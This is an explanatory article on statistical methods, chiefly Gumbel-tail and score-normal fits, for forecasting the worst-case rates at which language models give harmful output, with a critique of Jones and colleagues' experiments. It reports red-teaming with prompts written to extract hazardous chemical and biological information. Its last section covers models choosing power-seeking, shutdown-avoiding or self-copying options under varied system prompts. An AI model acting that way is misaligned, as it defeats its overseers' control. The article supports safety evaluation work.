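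The table compares the three models in the running example. All have a median of 0.001 and the same spread close to the median. The score-normal model needs a standard deviation of 0.267 to match that spread, because near a failure rate of 0.001 a tenfold increase adds about 1/3 to the score.

| Percentile | Plain lognormal | Logit-normal | Score-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.009% | 0.009% | 0.006% |
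| 90th | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 99th | 7.3% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| 99.9th | 30% | 23% | 4.8% |
| 99.99th | 94% | 49% | 7.7% |
| 99.999th | 258% | 72% | 11% |

Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the models differ by at most a factor of about 1.6. At the 99.99th percentile, the plain lognormal is 12 times as high as the score-normal model, far outside the factor-of-2 margin that the formula gives for 200 prompts.

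The plain lognormal and the logit-normal are almost identical at low failure rates, because the odds of a rare event are nearly the same as its probability. They differ noticeably only when failure rates reach tens of percent. The worst observed rate was around 15%, so an evaluator could not tell from the 200 prompts which distribution is correct, and would prefer the logit-normal because it does not allow failure rates above 100%.

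Moving up one standard deviation multiplies the failure rate p by 6.3 in the plain lognormal, whereas in the score-normal model it divides −log p by 1.31, which multiplies p by less as p rises. Starting from 0.1%, successive standard deviations in the score-normal model take the failure rate to 0.5%, 1.7%, 4.5% and 9.3%. The first step multiplies it by 5 and the fourth by only about 2.

On a log scale, the plain lognormal is symmetrical, while the score-normal model has a longer tail towards low rates. If the rates were measured exactly, this asymmetry would usually be enough to tell the two models apart with 200 prompts, but not with 20. However, most of the evidence for it is among the safest prompts. With 100 samples per prompt, nearly all of these would show no failures, whether their true rates were 0.009% or 0.006%.

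The choice of fitted model matters less for the average failure rate than for the worst case. The average is 0.55% under the plain lognormal and 0.28% under the score-normal model, so the expected number of failures in 10,000 responses is 55 or 28. An evaluator might accept an error of that size. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, however, the lognormal predicts failure almost every time, while the score-normal model predicts failure in about one in 13 responses.

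No single family of distributions is likely to suit every kind of failure. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined the tails of several scores on WildChat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The scores included response length, a toxicity classifier's rating of the response and the probability that the next token would come from a list of harmful openings. The shape of the tail differed greatly between scores, and also with the size of the fit set. Evaluators therefore need to recheck a family that worked for one behaviour before using it for another.

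### How ordinary prompts decide the fit

The mean and standard deviation weight every prompt equally, and only two of the 200 prompts are in the top 1%. A rise in the worst prompt's failure rate from 15% to 75% would be alarming, but it would move the fitted 99.9th percentile only from 30% to 32%.

The safest prompts can have a much larger effect. Suppose the developer adds a filter that divides the failure rates of the safest quarter of the prompts by ten and leaves the others unchanged. The mean of the logarithms falls from −3 to −3.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.16. The fitted 99th percentile rises from 7% to 27%, and the 99.9th rises from 30% to 210%. No prompt has become more dangerous, and the true 99th percentile is still 7%.

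This happens because a normal distribution is symmetrical, so data that spread further below the mean widen the fitted distribution equally above it. The evaluator has no particular reason to expect failure rates to behave this way, since the features that make a harmless prompt extremely harmless may have nothing to do with those that make an attack succeed. The symmetry is also why the treatment of zeros had such a large effect on the forecast in the previous section.

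### Mixtures of prompt types

Test sets often contain several types of prompt, such as direct requests, role-play and encoded text. Schwarzer and Niekum cite red-teaming studies in which successful attacks fell into distinct clusters. Even if the failure rates within each type are lognormal, those of the whole set need not be, because a mixture of different lognormal distributions isn't lognormal.

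For example, suppose 98% of prompts have a median failure rate of 0.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The other 2% have a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.3. Across all prompts, the logarithms of the failure rates have a mean of −3.94 and a standard deviation of 0.65. The table compares the true percentiles with those of a single lognormal fitted to all the prompts.

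| Percentile | True failure rate | Fitted lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 10% | 0.4% |
| 99.9th | 31% | 1.2% |
| 99.99th | 59% | 3.0% |

The fitted values are too low by a factor of 20 or more, even though a fit set of 200 prompts would contain about four of the dangerous type. Anyone reading the list of failure rates would notice them, but the fitted lognormal implies that only about one prompt in 300,000 has a failure rate above 10%.

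A mixture can also make the forecast too high. Suppose half of the prompts have a median failure rate of 0.01% and half have a median of 1%, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units. The gap between the groups raises the overall standard deviation to 1.04. The fitted 99th percentile is then 27%, but the true value is 4%. The evaluator can avoid both errors by labelling the prompts by type, fitting each type separately and combining the results in the proportions expected after release. This requires enough prompts of each type and a correct guess about which types matter.

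### Lognormal or power law

Researchers in other fields have argued for decades over whether their data have lognormal tails or heavier ones. The main alternative is the power law, under which the share of cases above a value falls by the same factor each time the value increases tenfold. In the lognormal example, this factor keeps growing. Half of the prompts have failure rates above 0.1%, and the share falls by a factor of 5 for rates above 1%, by a further factor of 17 for rates above 10%, and by a further factor of 70 for rates above 100%. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal bends downwards. However, Mitzenmacher notes that a lognormal with a large spread can look straight over several orders of magnitude.

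In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested how well data can distinguish a power law from other distributions. They drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on the graph, and on average their statistical test did not reject a power law for samples of that size from any of the three. They then examined 24 real datasets, including word counts, earthquakes and city sizes. A power law was plausible for 17, but they could rule out a lognormal for only one, the sizes of files requested over the web. Even with citation counts for 415,229 scientific papers, they could not tell which of the two distributions fit better.

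Clauset and colleagues point out that the choice between two distributions matters to anyone extrapolating to rare events, such as large earthquakes, because the forecasts can differ enormously even when both distributions fit the observed data equally well. In the running example, a power law with the same value and slope as the lognormal at the 99th percentile gives a failure rate of 36% at the 99.9th percentile, where the lognormal gives 30%. At the 99.99th percentile, the power law gives 175% and the lognormal gives 94%. Failure rates can't exceed 100%, so they can't follow either curve indefinitely, but they could follow one of them for some distance beyond the worst observed prompt.

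When the data don't show which distribution fits best, Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a theoretical reason to prefer one. The fact that factors multiply is a weak reason to prefer a lognormal, because Mitzenmacher found that small changes to a multiplicative process can produce a power law instead. *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound* (2022) describes a case that may involve both distributions. It fits a lognormal to 2,571 troubleshooting costs at a Japanese company. The curve matches most of the costs but not the ten or so highest, which range from about 10 to 100 times the average. Under the fitted curve, the chance that any of the 2,571 costs would reach 100 times the average is only about 1%. To explain these high costs, the paper adds a second multiplicative process that applies only to costs above a threshold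 and can't reduce any of them below its initial value.

Something similar could happen with failure rates, for example if a prompt that gets past a model's first refusal also weakens its later ones. A lognormal fitted to all the prompts' failure rates would then describe nearly all of them well but not the highest ones, which matter most.

### The case for using all the data

Despite these problems, a whole-distribution fit has an advantage when test prompts are scarce. The observed 99th percentile of 200 prompts depends on the two or three highest failure rates, and its 95% margin is roughly a factor of 2.6 each way if the rates are lognormal, compared with 1.6 for the fitted 99th percentile. Without the fit, the evaluator would need about 750 prompts to get a margin of 1.6. With 20 prompts, too few failure rates fall in the tail to study it separately, so fitting all of them may be the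 only practical option.

This trade makes most sense for percentiles inside the fit set or a little beyond it, where the plausible families still roughly agree. It is also easier to defend if the evaluator has evidence for the family from other data. For example, a developer that had measured 100,000 prompts on an earlier model could check which distribution described their tail, then use that distribution in a smaller test of a similar model. The evidence would be weaker if new safety training had changed how the later model refuses.

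In Jones and colleagues' results, score-normal forecasts for the worst of 10,000 prompts were slightly more accurate than Gumbel-tail forecasts with fit sets of 100 prompts, but fit sets of 1,000 hardly improved the score-normal forecasts. Ten times as many prompts should reduce sampling error by about two thirds, so most of the error probably came from the assumed shape of the distribution. More prompts can't correct that as long as the ordinary ones determine the fit.

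## Fitting only the highest failure rates

An evaluator who fits only the highest failure rates can ignore the distribution of ordinary prompts. However, few data points remain, often about ten, and many curves will pass close to ten points. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to expect a particular curve. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides a partial one. *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* (de Valk, 2013) lists flood protection, offshore structures and earthquake hazards among the theory's applications.

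### The largest of many values

Suppose we draw n independent values and keep only the highest. It is below x only if all n values are below x. If S(x) is the survival function, the probability of this is

(1 − S(x))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n · S(x)),

where the approximation holds when S(x) is small. Now suppose that the survival function is exponential, S(x) = e⁻ˣ. At x = log n + t, the product n · S(x) equals e⁻ᵗ, whatever n is. (All logarithms in this section are natural ones.) As n grows, the highest value moves up with log n, but its distribution around log n keeps the same form, exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Statisticians call this the Gumbel distribution.

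Other survival functions can lead to other forms, but there are only three in total. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare the theory to the central limit theorem, except that it applies to maxima, which tend towards one of the three forms after suitable shifting and rescaling. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) explains that the sign of the shape parameter ξ determines which one.

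| Shape parameter ξ | Form of the maximum | Upper tail of the original values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Weibull | Stops at a finite limit | Uniform |
| Zero | Gumbel | Thins out faster than any power law | Exponential, normal, lognormal |
| Positive | Fréchet | Follows a power law | Pareto, Student's t |

The Gumbel row covers the most varied group of distributions. According to *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013), it even includes some with a finite upper limit.

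### Values above a threshold

A fit set has only one maximum, so evaluators get more information from all the values above a high threshold u. As the threshold rises, the amounts by which values exceed it tend towards a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of these exceedances larger than x is then about

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) notes that no other distribution can arise as the limit, apart from trivial ones, which is the main reason for preferring this curve to the many others that could fit.

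When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). Each fixed increase in x then divides the remaining share by the same factor, so a graph of log survival against x is a straight line. The graph bends down towards a finite limit when ξ is negative and flattens out when ξ is positive. Solving for the one-in-n level gives

Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/ξ) · [(n · S(u))^ξ − 1],

or u + σ · log(n · S(u)) when ξ is zero.

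These are statements about a limit, so they do not tell the evaluator how high the threshold must be. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) shows that how far one can extrapolate depends on a further condition on how quickly the tail approaches its limiting form. The standard theory also assumes that the number of values above the threshold grows without limit while their share of the sample shrinks to zero. The top ten of 1,000 prompts is a small, fixed number, so the theory guarantees nothing about a forecast based on them.

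### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero for the elicitation score, which turns the forecast into an exercise in drawing a straight line:

1. Convert each failure rate p to its elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Rank the m scores in the fit set and keep the ten highest.
3. Estimate the survival function at each of these scores. For the i-th highest, the estimate is i/m.
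4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors in log S. The slope a is negative.
5. Find the score Q(n) at which the line reaches a survival of 1/n.
6. Convert this score back to a failure rate, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

For step 5, the evaluator sets log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b. The left side is −log n, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Schwarzer and Niekum give this formula. Jones and colleagues print log n − b instead of log n + b, but log n − b does not follow from the line before it.

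Suppose the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest score, which marks the one-in-100 level, is −1.6, and each tenfold increase in n raises the score by 0.6. Then a is about −3.84 and b is about −10.75.

| One-in-n level | Score | −log p | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.6 | 4.95 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 2.72 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.4 | 1.49 | 22.5% |
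| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 44% |

The first two rows fall within the data used for the fit, and the last two are forecasts. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give a one-in-100 level of 98%, but the level in the data is 0.7%.

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.55. This is the power law that Jones and colleagues report between −log p and the number of prompts.

### Reasons to expect a straight line

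Jones and colleagues base their expectation partly on an analogy with training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the log of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the log of computing power. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct text, so it has the same form as −log p. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of search, and a larger n resembles more computing power. If the analogy holds, the worst prompt's score should rise linearly with log n.

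They offer this only as intuition, and it is weak evidence. Training improves a model step by step, and the loss is an average over a large amount of text. The worst of n random prompts is instead a single chance result, and no draw builds on earlier ones.

They also appeal to the theorem about maxima. The log survival function of a Gumbel distribution is almost straight in its upper tail, and they argue that the same is true for any scores whose maxima tend towards a Gumbel distribution. But the theorem allows three forms and does not imply that the maxima of elicitation scores take this one. Even if they do, the slope may drift. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores and the highest of 100,000 both roughly follow a Gumbel distribution, but the second is about a quarter narrower.

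A better argument applies to failure rates close to 100%, where −log p is nearly the same as 1 − p. The scores there form a straight line if the share of prompts with failure rates above p shrinks as a power of 1 − p. The Beta distribution behaves this way, with a slope of −β, and so would many other smooth distributions that extend all the way to 100%. However, the argument does not apply to the ten rates in the example, which run only from 0.7% to 6.6%. At 6.6%, −log p is 2.72 and 1 − p is 0.93. The argument would also fail if some safeguard kept every failure rate below 30%, because no score could then exceed −0.19, but the fitted line would continue past that point.

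The straight line is therefore a reasonable first guess, and the case for it depends on how well it forecasts held-out prompts.

### Overprediction on a perfectly straight tail

The method's forecasts are too high on average even when the true tail is exactly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum call this part of the error the rank term. They measure it in units of how much the true score rises when n is multiplied by e (about 2.72). In the example, a tenfold increase in n adds 0.6 to the score, so one unit is 0.26.

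With ten scores and an extrapolation ratio of 100, the average forecast is 2.10 units above the true one-in-n level. The highest of n scores averages 0.58 units above that level, so the forecast exceeds the highest score in the deployment set by an average of 1.53 units. In the example, 2.10 units is a score difference of 0.55. If the true one-in-100,000 level is a failure rate of 44%, the average forecast score is about 0.75, which corresponds to a failure rate of 62%.

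| Extrapolation ratio | Average units above the one-in-n level | Average units above the realized maximum | True level in the example | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 22.5% | 35% |
| 100 | 2.10 | 1.53 | 44% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2.84 | 2.26 | 64% | 81% |

Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the values in the second and third columns by running the method on simulated exponential data a million times for each ratio. Jones and colleagues had noticed in one experiment that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations. The rank term would produce this pattern.

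Part of the bias comes from step 3. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at the one-in-1,000 level, but that score averages 0.58 units above this level. The tenth-highest score averages only 0.05 units above its assumed level. The ten scores are therefore more spread out than the method assumes, so the forecast rises too quickly with n.

The rest comes from the regression in step 4. The scores vary from one fit set to another while the ranks are fixed, but the regression treats the scores as exact and log survival as noisy. Noise in the scores, which are on the horizontal axis, flattens the regression line, so it reaches a survival of 1/n at a higher score. Together, the two effects make the forecast score rise about 32% too fast on average. Fitting the scores as a function of log survival instead would reduce this to about 21% and lower the overprediction at a ratio of 100 from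 2.10 to 1.42 units.

The estimates in step 3, which statisticians call plotting positions, also affect the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum use i/(m + 1), which makes almost no difference with 1,000 prompts. The worked example suggests that other formulas can matter, although Schwarzer and Niekum expect them to have little effect too. Hazen's formula, (i − 0.5)/m, halves the estimated survival at the highest score and hardly changes it at the tenth-highest. Applied to the same ten scores, it lowers the one-in-100,000 forecast from 44% to 31%. This may improve forecasts on average, because it offsets part of the rank term.

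An evaluator can avoid almost all of this bias and still use only ten scores. The average amount by which the nine highest scores exceed the tenth is an unbiased estimate of σ when the tail is exponential. A line that starts at the tenth-highest score and uses this estimate as its slope overpredicts by only about 0.05 units at any extrapolation ratio.

Schwarzer and Niekum regard the overprediction as a bias in the safer direction. It is less dangerous than an equally large underprediction, but it might lead a developer to delay a release or add restrictions. The overprediction is also an average, so a single forecast can still be far too low. With only nine exceedances, the estimated slope has a standard error of about a third of its value. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction would change the forecast from 44% to 22.5% or 64%, even if the tail were known to be straight.

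### Curved tails

If the tail is not straight, the error has another component, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the curvature term. Let q(y) be the true one-in-n score at y = log n. Leaving out smaller terms and any rare modes that the fit set missed, the average error of the forecast is roughly

q′(y) × rank coefficient + q″(y) × curvature coefficient,

where y = log m, the edge of the fit set. The first derivative, q′, is the unit used above. The second derivative, q″, is zero for a straight tail.

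When a tail is lighter than exponential, each tenfold increase in n adds less to the score than the one before. A line fitted to the top ten scores keeps rising at the earlier, faster rate, so it overpredicts. When the tail is heavier than exponential, each tenfold increase adds more than the last, so the line underpredicts. The curvature and rank terms therefore add up for light tails and partly cancel for heavy ones.

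The curvature coefficient is negative, and its magnitude grows quickly with the extrapolation ratio. For ten scores that lie exactly at their expected levels, it is about −6 at a ratio of 10, −17 at 100 and −33 at 1,000. A bend too slight to see in ten points can therefore cause a large error in a long extrapolation.

### Why normal and lognormal tails are not straight

The normal and lognormal distributions both belong to the Gumbel class, but that isn't enough for the Gumbel-tail method to suit them, because neither has a straight tail over the range that evaluators use. In the table, the exponential distribution has a mean of 1, the normal is a standard normal, and the lognormal is the exponential function of that normal. The last column shows the forecast from the top ten of 1,000 values, which are placed exactly at their expected levels to remove the rank term.

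| Distribution of the score | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 | Forecast for one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.64 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 22 | 41 | 71 | 45 |

The normal distribution's steps shrink from 0.76 to 0.63 to 0.55, and the lognormal's grow from 12 to 19 to 30. Both distributions belong to the Gumbel class because membership depends only on consecutive steps becoming almost equal far enough into the tail. But the normal distribution's steps come within 1% of each other only at probabilities of around one in 10⁵⁰.

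The small differences between such steps add up over a long forecast. De Valk considers extrapolations that lengthen as the sample grows, such as from the one-in-n level to the one-in-n² level. He proves that when the shape parameter is zero, the relative error disappears only under a restrictive condition, which the normal and lognormal distributions do not meet. For a normal distribution, a straight line from the one-in-n level to the one-in-n² level overestimates the true increase by about a fifth, even for extremely large n.

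de Valk proposes a broader family of tails with an additional parameter for this kind of bending. *Approximation and estimation of very small probabilities of multivariate extreme events* (2015) explains that the family offers a continuous range of forms for tails that the standard theory treats as a single case. It includes the normal and the lognormal, but the evaluator has to estimate the extra parameter from the same few scores.

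The effect depends on how widely the scores vary. In the previous section's score-normal example, with a median failure rate of 0.1%, the true one-in-100,000 level is 11%. With 1,000 prompts, curvature alone raises the Gumbel-tail forecast to 13.5%, and the rank term raises it to about 18%. Many evaluators would accept that error. If the scores had a lognormal tail, the forecast could be far too low, and the rank term would correct only part of the error.

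### Estimating the shape parameter

The evaluator can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a threshold, usually by maximum likelihood. This estimates ξ and σ together instead of assuming that ξ is zero, so the fitted tail can bend in either direction. The formula for Q(n) then gives the forecast.

The estimate of ξ can depend heavily on the scale used to measure the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) applied this method to the toxicity of responses from four open models to 30,000 prompts each. On the toxicity classifier's original 0-to-1 scale, the estimates of ξ above the 95th percentile ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. These values imply an extremely heavy tail with no upper limit, but the scores cannot exceed 1. After a logit transformation, the estimates above the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0.00, close to the value that the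 Gumbel-tail method assumes. However, Zhou scored only one response per prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how failure rates vary between prompts.

Small errors in ξ greatly change the forecast. The table uses the worked example, with the threshold at the one-in-100 level (u = −1.6) and σ = 0.26.

| Shape parameter ξ | Forecast for one in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% |
| −0.1 | 26% |
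| 0 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 90% |

Zhou uses a large-sample formula in which the standard error of the estimated ξ is (1 + ξ)/√N for N exceedances. With ten exceedances and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is about 0.32, so all five forecasts are compatible with the data. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 400 exceedances, or 40,000 prompts if the threshold is the 99th percentile, and a 95% interval would still run from about 26% to 69%. Zhou calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models requires at least 1,570 exceedances from each.

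Fixing ξ at zero avoids this uncertainty but biases the forecast if the true value is different. An evaluator with ten scores has little choice but to fix ξ, while one with several hundred can estimate it. The confidence interval for ξ then at least shows how much the forecast depended on the assumption.

### How many scores to fit

Using more than ten scores makes the slope less noisy. On a straight tail, the standard error with k scores is roughly proportional to 1/√k, falling from about a third of the slope for ten scores to a tenth for 100. The rank term also shrinks, though slowly.

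The drawback of fitting more scores is that the additional ones come from lower in the distribution. The top ten of 1,000 prompts cover the range from the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. The top 100 start at the one-in-10 level, and most of them fall below the one-in-100 level. Prompts that are only moderately risky then largely determine the slope, which is a milder form of the problem with fitting the whole distribution. In the score-normal example, where the true value is 11%, curvature alone raises the forecast to 13.5% with ten scores and to about 18% with 100.

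Engelke and colleagues describe choosing the number of exceedances, k, as a trade-off between bias and variance. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the error on a curved tail to fall at first as k increases and then rise. The best k depends on how curved the tail is, which the evaluator does not know in advance.

In tests on WildChat conversations, they used between ten and 500 top values to forecast the highest value in deployment sets ten times as large as the fit sets. When the score was the average negative log-probability of a response's tokens, the average overprediction rose from 1.13 units with ten values to 6.65 with 500, which they attribute to curvature. For response length, the forecast error stayed close to what the rank term alone predicts. That predicted error becomes negative at around 100 values, because the forecast approaches the one-in-n level while the actual maximum still averages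 0.58 units above it. With 500 values, the method underpredicted the longest response by 1.51 units.

The number ten therefore has no special justification. With a larger fit set, the evaluator can use more scores without lowering the threshold. The top 100 of 10,000 prompts start at the same one-in-100 level as the top ten of 1,000, but they give a much more precise slope and leave a shorter distance to extrapolate.

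## How the forecasts did against held-out prompts

The evidence for the Gumbel-tail method comes mainly from one set of experiments, which Jones and colleagues published in February 2025. They compared the method with the score-normal model on Claude models from 2024.

### Design of the main experiment

The experiment covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract one piece of hazardous information. The researchers discarded prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. They measured failure rates on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. In most tests, the failure rate was the probability that the model would output one specific sentence.

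The prompts were split into fit sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and each forecast was compared with the highest failure rate in the deployment set. A pool of 100,000 prompts is enough for nine separate trials with fit sets of 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000, but for only one trial when the deployment set has 50,000 prompts or more. The results for the largest deployment sets therefore depend more on chance.

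The main measure of accuracy is the log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value. A log error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

### Forecasts of the highest failure rate

The average log error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method, so its typical forecast was off by a factor of about 50. For the score-normal model it was 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The table averages the errors over all nine deployment sizes.

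| Prompts in the fit set | Gumbel-tail method | Score-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

With 100 prompts, the two forecasting methods performed similarly for deployment sets of up to 60,000, where their average log errors differed by at most 0.22. A clear gap appeared only at 70,000 and above, where there was one trial per substance and model.

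Only the Gumbel-tail method improved much with more data. Increasing the fit set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut its typical error from a factor of about 105 to 22, while the score-normal model's error fell only from about 260 to 210. Jones and colleagues suggest that a larger fit set makes the highest scores more likely to come from the extreme tail. With only 100 prompts, the top ten scores reach down to the one-in-10 level.

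The Gumbel-tail errors did not rise steadily as the deployment set grew, although the paper describes both methods as getting worse. With 1,000 prompts, the average Gumbel-tail log error was 1.29 for deployment sets of 10,000 and 1.21 for sets of 90,000. Over the same range, the score-normal error rose from 2.03 to 2.51.

The two methods also tended to err in opposite directions. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the score-normal forecast, more dangerously, in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare both figures with 50%, the share they would expect from an unbiased method. But the Gumbel-tail method forecasts the one-in-n level, and the highest of n failure rates exceeds that level about 63% of the time. An accurate forecast would therefore be too low in about 63% of cases, so the method's upward bias is larger than the comparison with 50% implies. The rank term may explain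 part of this bias.

### What an average log error of 1.7 means for a release decision

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, meaning a base-10 log error of at most 1. The average log error across the same forecasts was 1.7, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.4, a factor of about 2,500.

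Suppose a developer will not release a model if any prompt is likely to have a failure rate above one in 1,000, and the forecast for the worst prompt is one in 100,000. If that forecast is too low by a factor of 50, the actual rate is one in 2,000, which is still within the limit, but an error of a factor of 2,500 would make it one in 40. We don't know how many of the large errors were underestimates. If about a third were, as for all forecasts, then roughly one forecast in ten was too low by more than a factor of ten.

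The errors are less alarming in absolute terms. They averaged below 0.02, and most of the failure rates in this experiment were tiny because they were probabilities of one exact sentence. Forecasting one in a trillion when the truth is one in 100 million gives a log error of 4, but no release decision would depend on the difference. The average log error doesn't distinguish such misses from cases where a dangerous prompt looked safe.

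The paper's introduction reports a higher figure, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. Anthropic's summary of the research by Jones and colleagues repeats this figure but not the 72%. The detailed results don't include a fit set of 900 prompts. The 86% probably comes from 76 forecasts, one for each combination of 19 substances and four models. If so, sampling error alone would allow a true share from about 76% to 92%.

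Given these results, a high forecast is a good reason to test a model further, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety unless it is several orders of magnitude below the developer's limit.

### Forecasts of how many prompts exceed a threshold

The gap between the methods was much larger for the behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a threshold. Here the failure rate was the probability of one informative word in the set sentence, which is often high enough to cross the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.9 that Jones and colleagues used. They drew 1,000 random fit sets of m prompts for each substance. They made a forecast only if fewer than one prompt in m exceeded the threshold, so a fit set would contain less than one such prompt on average.

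The Gumbel-tail method's average log error fell from 0.84 (a factor of about 7) with 100 prompts to 0.76 (a factor of about 6) with 1,000. The score-normal method's error rose from 3.31 (a factor of about 2,000) to 4.04 (a factor of about 11,000), probably because larger fit sets limited the test to rarer events, where the assumed shape of the distribution matters more.

A moderate error in a percentile can become a much larger error in a frequency because the share of prompts above a given failure rate falls quickly as that rate rises. In the previous section's worked example, one prompt in 10,000 has a failure rate above 22.5%, and one in 100,000 has a failure rate above 44%. A forecast that put the one-in-100,000 level at 22.5%, about half its true value, would underestimate the share of prompts above 22.5% by a factor of ten.

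The score-normal model makes this worse because its tail thins at an increasing rate. A score-normal curve that matches the example at the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels gives a one-in-100,000 level of 34% instead of 44%. Under that curve, one prompt in 1.5 million has a failure rate above 50%, when the true share is one in 190,000. A score-normal model fitted to all the prompts usually starts with a larger error, since it isn't constrained to match the highest failure rates in the fit set.

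Averaging the logarithms of the forecasts over the random fit sets halved the Gumbel-tail error, to about 0.4, so about half of the error in a single Gumbel-tail forecast came from which prompts happened to be in the fit set. An evaluator with only one fit set can't average that part out. Averaging hardly changed the score-normal error, so that error came almost entirely from the assumed shape.

### Forecasts of at least one failure

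Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt receives one response. They used fit sets of 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk for deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 prompts, combining measured failure rates for ordinary prompts with Gumbel-tail forecasts for the rarest ones. This method had an average log error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the score-normal model.

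Both errors grew slowly with deployment size, from 1.14 to 1.36 for the Gumbel-tail method and from 2.31 to 2.69 for the score-normal model. The deployments of 200,000 and 500,000 reused the same 100,000 prompts, so they could not contain a prompt worse than the worst of those. As the paper acknowledges, the figures used as the actual risk in these deployments are therefore slightly too low.

### Forecasts from sampled responses

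The smaller test, which sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords, is closer to a real evaluation. Jones and colleagues used prompts from two different instructions and included only substances for which every prompt in a first batch of 100 had a measured failure rate below 0.5. Fit sets again had 100 to 1,000 prompts, but the deployment sets had only 1,000 to 10,000.

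The average log error for the highest failure rate was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The average absolute error is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix. Both list the log error as 0.17, so the 0.172 may be the log error, entered by mistake in place of the absolute error.

These forecasts were far more accurate than those for exact sentences, but the task was also easier. With 100 samples per prompt, the lowest measured rate above zero is 1%, so a forecast of at least 1% can't have a log error above 2. Jones and colleagues could not fit the score-normal model to these data, so they compared against a simpler baseline that used the highest failure rate in the fit set as its forecast. The baseline had an average absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47.

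The most useful results come from cases in which some deployment prompt had a failure rate above 0.5 but no fit-set prompt did. In these cases, the Gumbel-tail forecast had an average absolute error of 0.16, while the highest fit-set rate was too low by 0.57 on average. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of them, so a developer using 0.5 as an alarm level would have had a warning that the fit-set rates alone would not have triggered. The 75% does not account for false alarms, in which the forecast exceeds 0.5 but no deployment prompt does. A method that tends to overpredict could produce many of these.

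For the share of prompts above a threshold, the average log error was 0.76, about the same as in the test with informative words.

### Forecasts of misaligned choices

Another experiment varied the system prompt, the text a developer uses to tell a model what role to play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, with varying tones and levels of detail. The same model then answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. The failure rate was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option, and the forecast was of the highest failure rate under any of the system prompts.

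On individual questions, the average absolute error was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the score-normal model. The summary of the work by Jones and colleagues describes this as an error 2.5 times lower. But these averages include questions on which at least one system prompt in the fit set had already made the model prefer the misaligned option. The evaluator needs no forecast in those cases, and the highest failure rate is probably easier to predict because it cannot exceed 100%. On the remaining questions, the Gumbel-tail method had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the score-normal model.

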